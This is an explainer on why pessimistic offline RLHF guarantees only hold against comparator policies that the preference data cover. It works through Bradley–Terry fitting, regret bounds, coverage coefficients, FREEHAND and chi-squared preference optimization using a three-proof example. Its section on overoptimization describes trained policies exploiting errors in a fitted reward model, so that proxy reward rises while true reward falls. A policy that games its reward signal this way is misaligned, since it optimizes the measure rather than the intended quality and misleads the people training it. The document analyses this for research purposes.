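# Why pessimistic RLHF guarantees only compete with policies the preference data covers

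## Background: learning a policy from a fixed set of comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. It uses comparisons because most people can pick the more helpful of two answers, though nobody can write a formula for helpfulness. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes the procedure behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models in three steps. Engineers train a language model with supervised learning, fit a reward model (a network that gives each response a score) to human rankings of sampled responses, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. Often they collect no more rankings once the last step begins, so how good the model can get depends heavily on which responses people compared.

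Suppose a model can give only three responses to the prompt "Prove that there are infinitely many primes". Response A is Euclid's complete proof. Response B is the same proof with a step missing. Response C is a short, unfamiliar argument that may be an elegant proof or may contain a hidden mistake. A policy assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, so a language model is a policy. The sampling policy, which produces the responses for labelling, gives A with probability 0.5, B with 0.499 and C with 0.001.

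The engineers draw responses two at a time, discard pairs in which both are the same, and show the rest to a judge. If they keep 100 pairs, the chance that C appears in none of them is about two in three. Suppose C doesn't appear, and the judge prefers A to B in 73 of the 100 pairs. These pairs and their labels are the preference data.

### From labels to a reward function

To turn labels into scores, RLHF usually relies on a model of choice that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response has a reward $r$, and the judge prefers A to B with probability

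$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. The model treats every label as a noisy reading of a single scale and doesn't separately represent differences in what judges want.

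Maximum-likelihood fitting then picks the reward function under which the observed labels are most probable. Here only the difference $\Delta = r(A) - r(B)$ matters, and the quantity to maximise is

$$73 \log \sigma(\Delta) + 27 \log \sigma(-\Delta).$$

The maximum is at $\Delta = \log(73/27) \approx 0.99$, where $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.73$. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to 1.44. Real reward models are trained by maximising the same kind of sum over many thousands of prompts. InstructGPT's labellers ranked several responses at once, and OpenAI split each ranking of $K$ responses into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. If the judge had preferred A all 100 times, the likelihood would have kept rising as $\Delta$ grew, so no finite value would have been best. Zhu and colleagues therefore cap the size of the reward parameters in their analysis.

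Comparisons identify only differences in reward. Adding 10 to the rewards of both A and B leaves every probability in the formula unchanged. The constant can even differ between prompts, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A reward of 0.99 for A is therefore meaningful only relative to a chosen zero point, such as the reward of response B or the average reward of the reference policy, the model from which training starts. This choice doesn't affect which of two policies is better, since both must answer the same prompts and the constants cancel, but it does affect how certain an estimate looks. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses in which the error bound for one response's reward alone can grow without limit, while the bound for the difference between the two rewards stays small.

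In the last step the engineers change the policy to raise its expected reward under the fitted function $\hat r$, usually with a penalty for drift. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, write the objective as expected reward minus $\eta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The policy that maximises it has a simple form:

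$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\eta}.$$

Each response's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its fitted reward, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. When $\eta$ is small, the rewards affect the final probabilities more than the starting probabilities do.

### Regret, comparators and coverage

Training on the 100 labels alone is offline learning. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) defines this as learning from a dataset collected beforehand, with no further interaction. In the running example, the sampling policy and the reference policy are the same model, but they differ whenever a team trains its own model on comparisons of other models' responses. For example, Xiong and colleagues report that Meta started training Llama 2 with 1.5 million open-source comparisons.

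To judge the trained policy $\hat\pi$, one needs something to measure it against. A comparator policy $\pi$ is any policy chosen for that purpose, and the regret of $\hat\pi$ is the comparator's expected true reward minus its own:

$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi; \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r^*(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat\pi}[r^*(y)],$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward function. Many papers take the best possible policy as the comparator and call the result suboptimality, but nothing in the definition requires this. Let the true rewards be 1 for A and 0 for B. A policy that gives A and B equally often earns 0.5, so its regret against a comparator that always gives A is 0.5. Against a comparator that always gives C, the regret is 2.5 if C deserves a reward of 3, and −1.5 if C deserves −1. A negative regret means that the trained policy is the better of the two.

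The support of a policy is the set of responses to which it gives nonzero probability. Response C is in the sampling policy's support even though none of the 100 pairs include it. Support would be enough with unlimited data, because C would eventually appear. But when data is limited, what matters is coverage, meaning how often the sampling policy produces the responses that the comparator gives. The always-A comparator gives A twice as often as the sampling policy does, and the always-C comparator gives C a thousand times as often. At these rates, the engineers would need about 25,000 pairs to get 100 that include C.

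### Rewards that no label has tested

The likelihood for the 100 comparisons contains no term for C, so every value of $r(C)$ fits the labels equally well. A neural network still assigns C a reward, based on whatever resemblance it has learned between C and the responses it trained on, but there is no label to check that reward against.

Suppose B's reward is set to zero and C's fitted reward is 3, but C contains a hidden mistake and its true reward is −1. The table shows the results of the formula for the optimised policy, with A's fitted reward rounded to 1.

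| Drift penalty $\eta$ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Expected fitted reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 1.07 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | under 0.001 | 0.98 | 2.96 | −0.96 |

At first, optimisation moves probability from B to A, a shift the labels support, and both the fitted and true rewards rise. Between $\eta = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the fitted reward rises by 0.31 while the true reward hardly changes. By $\eta = 0.2$, the policy gives C almost every time. The drift penalty delays this outcome but contains no information about whether C is good.

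The name for this pattern is overoptimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, define it as a regime in which raising the fitted reward strictly lowers the true one. Systematic measurements of it came from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who let a "gold-standard" reward model supply the labels in place of humans, so that they could measure the true reward cheaply at every stage. They found the rise and fall both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, where the system draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. For reinforcement learning their fitted curve is

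$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the reward model and of its dataset. The curve peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$ and falls from there. Doing without a separate reward model is no remedy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve also fits methods that train the policy on the comparisons directly, with GPT-4's verdicts standing in for the true reward.

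Xiong and colleagues attribute the fall to missing coverage: a reward model trained on the starting policy's responses tracks the truth near that policy, and loses track as training moves probability to responses the data lack. Aouad and colleagues make a related point exactly, in a deliberately bare model. Each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. A response that appears in no comparison then keeps its expected reward of $\mu$, whatever the labels on other responses turn out to be. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, no method of any kind can improve on a starting policy that ignores reward by more than

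$$s\sqrt{2 \log(1 + 2pM)},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If all are relevant, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow 5.4. Independence makes the model harsher than practice, because real reward models do carry some information from one response to a similar one. Even so, the predicted growth with the square root of $\log M$ fitted their experiments closely, with $R^2$ between 97% and 99%, when a reward model of 70 billion parameters supplied the labels and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion learned from them.

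Having only one comparison for a response can mislead training as badly as having none. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses whose true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. All the comparisons but one are between the first and second responses, and the remaining one is between the second and third. The judge gets that single comparison wrong with probability 0.27. When this happens, no other comparison corrects the error, so maximum likelihood rates both the first and second responses above the third, and the trained policy usually gives one of the two worst responses. As long as only one comparison involves the third response, the expected regret against the best response stays at 0.1 or more, however many times the first two are compared.

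### Where pessimism came from

The standard response to untested estimates is pessimism. A pessimistic learner calculates each policy's value under the reward function least favourable to it that is consistent with the data, then chooses the policy with the highest such value. In the running example, suppose the learner considers any reward between −3 and 3, with B at zero. A's lowest value is about 0.55, the bottom of its interval. C's is −3, because no label rules that out. The learner therefore chooses A.

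The theory behind this rule comes from offline reinforcement learning, where the data record actions and the numerical rewards that followed, as in medical records or logs of human driving. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain the need for it with a one-step choice among actions. If the noise in each reward has standard deviation 1, the average over $N$ trials of an action has standard deviation $1/\sqrt{N}$. Averages for rarely tried actions are therefore the noisiest, and a learner that takes the highest average tends to pick one of these actions. If 100 actions are each tried once and every true reward is 0, the highest average will be about 2.5. Jin and colleagues subtract from each estimate a penalty that reflects its uncertainty. They prove that this removes the harm done by chance overestimates, leaving only the uncertainty about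 the best policy's own actions, which no algorithm can remove. They credit several earlier methods that had worked well in experiments by penalising poorly covered actions or keeping the policy away from them.

Pessimism also let theorists assume less about the data. Many earlier results needed all-policy coverage, meaning a dataset that covers whatever any policy might do. Che points out that this is demanding in Go, where almost every position can be reached by some policy. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) needed coverage of only one policy, which they measured by how much more often that policy takes its actions than the data do. They stated their results for the optimal policy and noted that any other competing policy could take its place. They also found that copying the most frequent action does better than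 pessimism in a one-step choice where the best action makes up more than half of the data. Later that year, *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) stated the guarantee in the form still used, that the learned policy is comparable to any policy the offline data cover.

Banghua Zhu and Jiantao Jiao, who co-wrote the 2021 *Bridging* paper, applied its approach to human comparisons in a 2023 paper with Michael Jordan. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan and colleagues, 2023) extended it to broader classes of reward function, and Xiong and colleagues added the penalty for drift from the reference policy. In all this work, the regret bound depends on how well the data cover the comparator.

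For the three proofs of the prime theorem, the pessimistic policy always gives A, so its regret against the always-A comparator is zero. Its regret against the always-C comparator is −2 if C has a hidden mistake, and 2 if C is the elegant proof that deserves a reward of 3. The 100 labels are the same in both cases. So when a paper reports low regret for a method, the first thing to check is which policies the method was compared with.

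## What the guarantee promises and how it is proved

Pessimistic methods represent uncertainty in different ways, but the same short argument proves their regret bounds. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives a general version of this argument for FREEHAND, an algorithm that works with any reward class, including neural networks. In the paper's setting, judges compare trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions such as a robot's movements. The results also apply to language models, because a response is a trajectory whose actions are tokens.

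### From a fitted reward to a pessimistic policy

FREEHAND begins as ordinary RLHF does, with the maximum-likelihood reward function $\hat r$. Ordinary RLHF then ignores every other function. FREEHAND keeps each one whose log-likelihood $\ell$ is within a tolerance $\zeta$ of the best:

$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, r : \ell(r) \ge \ell(\hat r) - \zeta \,\}.$$

For the 100 comparisons of proofs A and B, a tolerance of 2 keeps the reward functions that score A 0.56 to 1.46 higher than B, which is nearly the standard 95% interval. It doesn't restrict C's reward, which can still be anything from −3 to 3 when B's is set to zero.

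Because comparisons fix only differences in reward, the algorithm then measures each policy's value relative to the reference policy,

$$V_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(y)],$$

and picks the policy that does best under the reward function least favourable to it:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} V_r(\pi).$$

In the example, always giving A is worth at least 0.276 more than the reference, which gives A and B about equally often. In the worst case, A's reward is only 0.56 above B's, and C, which the reference occasionally gives, has a reward of 3. Always giving C could be worth 3.73 less than the reference. The policy with the best worst case gives A with probability 0.999 and C with probability 0.001, and is worth at least 0.278 more than the reference. Because it gives C exactly as often as the reference does, C's unknown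 reward cancels in the comparison. Dropping C altogether would be a small risk, since C might be the elegant proof. If the reference always gave B, the pessimistic choice would be always to give A.

Zhu and colleagues studied the special case in which reward is linear. Each response has a list of $d$ numbers, its features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. In a language model, the features usually come from the network with its last layer removed. The plausible weights then form an ellipsoid around the fitted ones, and the minimisation has an exact solution:

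$$\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} V_r(\pi) = V_{\hat r}(\pi) - (\text{radius}) \times (\text{uncertainty about } \pi).$$

The radius shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The uncertainty is large when the policy's average features differ from the reference's in a direction that few comparisons have tested. This algorithm, pessimistic maximum likelihood, therefore amounts to fitting a reward model as usual and then subtracting a penalty for poor coverage.

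### The proof in four inequalities

The proof needs a measure of how errors on the data carry over to the comparator $\pi$. For a candidate reward function $r$, let $e(r)$ be its root-mean-square error, over pairs drawn as in the preference data, in predicting the true difference in reward between the two responses. The feature coverage coefficient is

$$D_\pi = \max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r} \frac{V_{r^*}(\pi) - V_r(\pi)}{e(r)}\right\},$$

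where the supremum runs over the reward class. If $D_\pi = 5$, a function that is off by 0.1 on the data can undervalue the comparator by at most 0.5.

Let $r_\pi$ be the function in $\mathcal{R}$ least favourable to the comparator, and suppose that $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward function $r^*$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
V_{r^*}(\hat\pi) &\ge \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} V_r(\hat\pi) && (1)\\
\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} V_r(\hat\pi) &\ge \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} V_r(\pi) = V_{r_\pi}(\pi) && (2)\\
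V_{r^*}(\pi) - V_{r_\pi}(\pi) &\le D_\pi\, e(r_\pi) && (3)\\
e(r_\pi) &\le \kappa \sqrt{\frac{c \log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{n}} && (4)
\end{aligned}$$

Inequality (1) holds because the true reward function is one of the candidates in the minimum, and (2) holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest worst-case value of any policy. Together they show that the regret, $V_{r^*}(\pi) - V_{r^*}(\hat\pi)$, is at most $V_{r^*}(\pi) - V_{r_\pi}(\pi)$, the amount by which the comparator's worst-case value falls below its true value. The comparator's coverage enters at (3), which is the definition of $D_\pi$, and (4) is a statistical fact about the functions in $\mathcal{R}$.

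The trained policy's coverage does not appear in (1). The policy's worst-case value may be far below its true value and (1) would still hold, because the proof only needs the worst-case value not to be too high. A greedy learner instead maximises the fitted reward $\hat r$, so its regret is at most the amount by which $\hat r$ undervalues the comparator plus the amount by which it overvalues the chosen policy. Bounding the overvaluation requires data that cover the chosen policy. Nobody knows beforehand which policy that will be, so the usual proofs assume all-policy coverage.

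The proof assumed that $\mathcal{R}$ contains $r^*$, which holds with high probability if the tolerance $\zeta$ is large enough. Suppose the class has $M$ reward functions. For each one, consider the probability of the observed labels under that function divided by their probability under $r^*$. If the labels come from $r^*$, this ratio averages 1. A nonnegative quantity with an average of 1 exceeds $M/\delta$ with probability at most $\delta/M$, so the chance that any of the $M$ ratios does so is at most $\delta$. A tolerance of $\zeta = \log(M/\delta)$ therefore keeps $r^*$ in $\mathcal{R}$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$. With 1,000 candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, the tolerance is 9.9. For infinite classes, Zhan and colleagues replace $M$ with a bracketing number $\mathcal{N}$, roughly the number of functions needed to match every function's predicted label probabilities to within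 $1/n$.

The proof of (4) uses a standard result that any function whose likelihood is close to the best also predicts label probabilities accurately on average. It then converts errors in probability into errors in reward, which introduces the factor $\kappa$.

### What each factor costs

Putting the inequalities together gives the paper's main theorem. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi; \pi) \le \sqrt{\frac{c\, D_\pi^2\, \kappa^2 \log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{n}}.$$

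The theorem assumes that the probability that the judge prefers one option to another is a known increasing function of the difference in their rewards, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. It also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and some $r_{\max}$, and that the reward class contains the true reward function (realizability).

The regret bound shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons $n$, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. Doubling $D_\pi$ doubles the bound, and offsetting that also takes four times as many comparisons. The complexity of the reward class enters only through a logarithm, which for linear rewards grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. Asking for more certainty raises the bound only slightly, because $\delta$ is inside the same logarithm. The constant $c$ doesn't depend on the problem, but the paper doesn't give its value.

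The factor $\kappa$ is one over the smallest slope of the choice function. For Bradley–Terry,

$$\kappa = 2 + e^{r_{\max}} + e^{-r_{\max}}.$$

The constant $\kappa$ reflects how hard it is to measure a large gap in quality from a judge's labels. A response whose reward is higher by 5 wins 99.3% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 6 wins 99.8%, so telling the two apart takes many labels. $\kappa$ is about 5 when rewards span a range of 1, and about 405 when they span a range of 6, as in the example of the three proofs.

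Taken literally, the bound requires about 6.5 million comparisons to guarantee regret below 0.5 when $c$ and $D_\pi$ are both 1, the span is 6, $\delta = 0.05$, and there are 1,000 candidate reward functions. The proof uses the smallest slope everywhere, although most comparisons involve smaller gaps, where the slope is much steeper. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing how regret depends on coverage than for deciding how many labels to collect.

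### Why the best-fitting reward is not enough

The greedy learner's proof needs more coverage, and Zhu and colleagues show that the learner can actually do worse, so the gap is not just due to a weak proof. In their problem of four responses, a single wrong label misleads maximum likelihood. The features explain why pessimism succeeds on the same data. The true weights are $(-1,\ 0.1,\ 0.9)$, and the learner knows that the weights sum to zero and that their squares add up to at most 4. The third feature is zero for every response, and its weight is included only to make the weights sum to zero.

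Responses 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so the $n-1$ comparisons between them give an accurate estimate of the second weight. The single comparison between responses 2 and 3 is the only evidence about the first weight. The table shows the result when the judge gets that comparison wrong and $n$ is very large. The worst case is relative to response 3, with a tolerance of $\zeta = 2$.

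| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.36 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 | −1.46 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A single label in favour of response 2 pushes the first weight as high as the cap allows, so the greedy learner gives response 1, with a regret of 1. For large $n$ the expected regret is therefore about 0.27, the probability of the wrong label. This is well above the theorem's lower bound of 0.1, which is stated for every $n$ above one. The published proof multiplies the probability of an error, at least 0.26, by the probability that the other labels are reasonably balanced, at least 0.5. With a regret of 1, this gives 0.13. As written, the step about balanced labels covers $n$ above 500. The paper's simulation covers sample sizes from 10 to 500, with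 100 runs at each. The greedy policy stayed poor in these runs, while the pessimistic policy's regret shrank.

The pessimistic learner avoids the mistake because one label is weak evidence. The true first weight of −1 fits the wrong label only about 1.1 units of log-likelihood worse than the fitted weight does, however large $n$ is. With a tolerance of 2, the true reward function therefore stays in the set, and it gives responses 1 and 2 much lower rewards than response 3.

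Response 4 is the best of the four and appears in no comparison. The pessimistic learner can still choose it, because the judge has compared responses 1 and 2 $n-1$ times, and they differ in the same feature as responses 4 and 3. With 6,400 comparisons and a tolerance of 2, response 4's worst-case reward is above zero about 98% of the time, and the learner chooses it. Otherwise, the learner chooses response 3 and has a regret of 0.1.

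The example shows that greedy training can fail when the data cover the best policy well, which is the case where the pessimistic bound guarantees success. It doesn't show that greedy training fails on every dataset with uneven coverage. If a fixed share of the comparisons involved response 3, instead of just one comparison, correct labels would eventually outnumber wrong ones and the greedy learner would recover.

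### Pessimism without a search over reward functions

FREEHAND is hard to run because, for every policy it considers, it has to find the least favourable of all plausible reward functions, and no efficient way to do this exactly is known for neural networks. Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the strict limit on likelihood with a penalty, then alternating between small updates that improve the policy and ones that make the reward function less favourable to it. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the guarantee no longer follows if the penalty is the loss in likelihood and its weight is not tuned. They instead penalise a reward function when its reward differences on pairs of unlabelled trajectories deviate from those of $\hat r$. This restores a regret bound, which still depends on coverage. On simulated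 control tasks, the method performed about as well as the best existing ones.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, remove the adversarial reward function. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats $\beta \log z$ as the reward of response $y$, where $z = \pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ and $\beta$ is a constant. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization, replaces $\log z$ with $z + \log z$ and limits how large the resulting reward differences can get.

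This small change adds a penalty on the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, which depends directly on coverage. Let

$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

be the average response coverage coefficient, where the reference policy is also the sampling policy. The chi-squared divergence is $(C_\pi - 1)/2$, so penalising it is the same as penalising poor coverage. The KL penalty is much weaker at large ratios. If rewards span $R$, the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ can give a response up to about $e^{R/\beta}$ times as often as the reference does. Under the new penalty the limit is about $1 + R/\beta$. For $R/\beta = 10$, that is a factor of 11 instead of 22,000.

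A simplified version, with an explicit reward model and only the chi-squared penalty, shows how this replaces the search for a worst case. Suppose the fitted reward $\hat r$ has a root-mean-square error of $\epsilon$ on reward differences in the data. It can then misjudge any policy's relative value by at most $\epsilon\sqrt{C_\pi}$. The trained policy maximises $V_{\hat r}(\pi) - \beta C_\pi$, so

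$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi;\pi) \le \epsilon\sqrt{C_\pi} + \beta C_\pi - \beta C_{\hat\pi} + \epsilon\sqrt{C_{\hat\pi}}.$$

Since $\epsilon\sqrt{C_{\hat\pi}}$ is at most $\beta C_{\hat\pi} + \epsilon^2/(4\beta)$, the penalty cancels the trained policy's coverage term, which FREEHAND removed by taking the worst case.

The theorem that Huang and colleagues prove for the full method has the same shape. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, for all comparators at once and up to a constant factor,

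$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi;\pi) \lesssim s\sqrt{C_\pi} + \beta C_\pi + \frac{s^2}{\beta}, \qquad s = V_{\max}\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ bounds the true rewards, $V_{\max}$ bounds the reward differences implied by the candidate policies, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. As its form of realizability, the theorem assumes that one of these policies is the ideal policy under the combined penalty.

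Choosing $\beta$ well requires knowing the comparator's $C_\pi$. If $C_\pi = 100$, the best setting is $\beta = s/10$, which gives a bound of $30s$. When $C_\pi$ is unknown, the paper's suggested setting is $\beta = s$, which gives $111s$ for the same comparator. Reducing that to the original $30s$ would take about 14 times as many preference comparisons. In general, the number of comparisons needed with $\beta = s$ grows with $C_\pi^2$ instead of $C_\pi$. But tuning $\beta$ for a comparator with large $C_\pi$ weakens the guarantee against those with small $C_\pi$. Against the reference policy, where $C_\pi = 1$, the bound is $3s$ with $\beta = s$ and about $11s$ with $\beta = s/10$.

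When the policies come from a reward class, some value of $\beta$ achieves the better rate for every comparator at once, but the paper says it is unclear how to find that value from data. FREEHAND avoids this difficulty because its tolerance $\zeta$ depends on the reward class and not on the comparator, but it requires more computation.

A policy trained this way does nearly as well as any policy the reference covers well, which Huang and colleagues describe as effectively "the best one can hope for in the purely offline setting". They reason that labels carry little information about responses the reference rarely gives, and lower bounds in related settings support this argument. DPO does not meet that standard even when coverage is good. In a problem they construct, DPO's regret after $n$ comparisons shrinks only as $1/\log n$ for any value of $\beta$, while the new method's regret shrinks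 as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Halving DPO's regret there would require squaring the number of comparisons. The new method also beat DPO in preliminary summarisation tests.

### Reading the bound as a floor

A regret bound against one comparator is easy to mistake for a prediction about where training will end up. It is easier to interpret when rearranged. In FREEHAND's proof, the events that have to go right are that $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward function and that everything in $\mathcal{R}$ is accurate on the data. Neither involves the comparator, so when both hold, the bound holds against all comparators together:

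$$V_{r^*}(\hat\pi) \ \ge\ \max_{\pi}\ \big\{\, V_{r^*}(\pi) - w\, D_\pi \,\big\}, \qquad w = \kappa\sqrt{\frac{c\log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For every comparator policy, the trained policy improves on the reference by at least the comparator's own improvement minus a penalty that depends on how well the preference data covers that comparator. The comparator does not have to be chosen before training.

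Suppose that C is the elegant proof, with a reward of 3, and that there are enough comparisons to make $w = 0.1$. When the reference policy supplied the data, $D_\pi$ is at most $\sqrt{C_\pi}$, which gives these values:

| Comparator | Improvement over reference | Upper limit on $D_\pi$ | Improvement minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always A | 0.50 | 1.4 | 0.36 |
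| A 95%, C 5% | 0.60 | 2.1 | 0.39 |
| Always C | 2.5 | 31.6 | −0.7 |

The trained policy is guaranteed to improve on the reference by at least 0.39. The strongest guarantee comes from a policy that gives C slightly more often than C appears in the data, not from the best policy or the best-covered one.

The reference's coefficient is zero because its value relative to itself is zero under every reward function. The trained policy is therefore no worse than the reference, however few comparisons there are. For this reason, Zhan and colleagues recommend using the policy that produced the data as the reference, so that training can't produce a worse one. A team that starts from a different model could subtract that model's value instead. This would keep training from making the team's model worse, but the data would have to cover the ways a better policy differs from that model. Chi-squared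 preference optimization has a slightly weaker guarantee, that the trained policy is never much worse than the reference.

Even this protection depends on realizability. If no function in the class matches the judge's preferences, the true reward function isn't in $\mathcal{R}$, and inequality (1) can fail. A policy can then score higher than the reference under every function the learner considers and still be worse.

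If a comparator's advantage over the reference exceeds $w D_\pi$, the trained policy is guaranteed to improve on the reference by at least the difference. Calculating this lower limit requires the true rewards, which the engineers don't have. They can in principle calculate the trained policy's worst-case value, which by inequality (1) is also a lower limit on its improvement. In the example with 100 comparisons and a tolerance of 2, that worst-case value was 0.278. If A's true reward is 1 and B's is 0, the actual improvement is 0.499.

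The table's last column is negative for the policy that always gives C, so the bound guarantees less than the reference already provides. The bound is vacuous in this case, but it is only an upper limit, so regret can still be low, or negative if C contains a hidden mistake. If C is the elegant proof, a learner whose reward class correctly relates C to proofs that people have compared might choose it anyway, as the pessimistic learner chose response 4 in Zhu and colleagues' problem. $D_\pi$ would then be far below the limit of 31.6, which allows for reward functions that treat every response as unrelated to the rest.

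## Computing coverage from response probabilities

The limit of 31.6 for the always-C policy is the square root of 1,000, because that policy produces C a thousand times as often as the sampling policy does. The calculation uses response probabilities but not rewards, so engineers can estimate how many comparisons they would need to reach a goal before they pay for any.

### The maximum and the average ratio

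Let $\mu$ be the sampling policy. For each response $y$, the ratio $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$ is how many times more often the comparator gives $y$ than the sampling policy does. The coefficient $C_\pi$ in the chi-squared bound averages these ratios over the comparator's responses, and a stricter coefficient takes the largest of them:

$$C^{\max}_\pi = \max_y \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}, \qquad C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right] = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\mu(y)}.$$

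A comparator that gives proof A 95% of the time and proof C 5% of the time has ratios of 1.9 and 50. The maximum ratio is 50 and the average is $0.95 \times 1.9 + 0.05 \times 50 \approx 4.3$. With many prompts, the maximum and the average are taken over prompts as well as responses, so a single badly covered prompt can dominate both. For example, if the average is 1 on each of 999 prompts and a million on one more, the overall average is about 1,000.

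The maximum counts the comparator's worst-covered response in full, however rarely the comparator gives it. Suppose a comparator copies the sampling policy, except that once in a million times it gives a response that the sampling policy gives once in a trillion. Its maximum is a million, but its average is about 2. Huang, Block and colleagues point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) that policies built from exponentials of a score, as language models are, can have an exponentially large maximum while the average stays small.

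The average appears in regret bounds because of the way reward errors carry over from one policy to another. Let $\Delta(y)$ be the error in the fitted reward of $y$, and let $\epsilon$ be its root-mean-square size on responses from the sampling policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\,\Delta\right] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\mu}\right)^2\right]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[\Delta^2]} = \sqrt{C_\pi}\;\epsilon.$$

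The inequality can hold with equality. If the fitted rewards of A and B are correct and C's is too high by 1, the root-mean-square error is $\sqrt{0.001} \approx 0.032$. For the always-C policy, the bound multiplies this by $\sqrt{1000}$, which gives 1, the actual error in C's reward.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that the average ratio comes from using squared error, and that there is no prior reason to prefer this ratio to other measures of coverage. If a team knew only the average absolute error of its reward model, the same argument would need the maximum ratio instead.

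The maximum ratio also matters for best-of-N sampling when the reward model used to choose the response has errors. Each extra draw makes the batch more likely to contain a response as good as the comparator's, but also more likely to contain one whose estimated reward is far too high. Huang, Block and colleagues show that with a well-chosen N, regret shrinks in proportion to the reward model's error $\epsilon$ if the maximum ratio is bounded. If only the average is bounded, they prove that regret can shrink as slowly as $\epsilon^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants and coverage, an error of 0.001 can then mean a regret of 0.01 instead of 0.001.

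### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

For chi-squared preference optimization, Huang and colleagues define the divergence as $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[(\pi/\mu - 1)^2]$, so $C_\pi$ is 1 plus twice the divergence. Many papers, including *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025), leave out the one half, so there $C_\pi$ is 1 plus the divergence. Confusing the two conventions makes a large coefficient wrong by a factor of nearly two.

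KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio instead of the ratio itself. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so $\text{KL} \le \log C_\pi$, an inequality that *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) uses in its proofs. A large KL divergence therefore guarantees a large $C_\pi$, but $C_\pi$ can still be large when the KL divergence is small.

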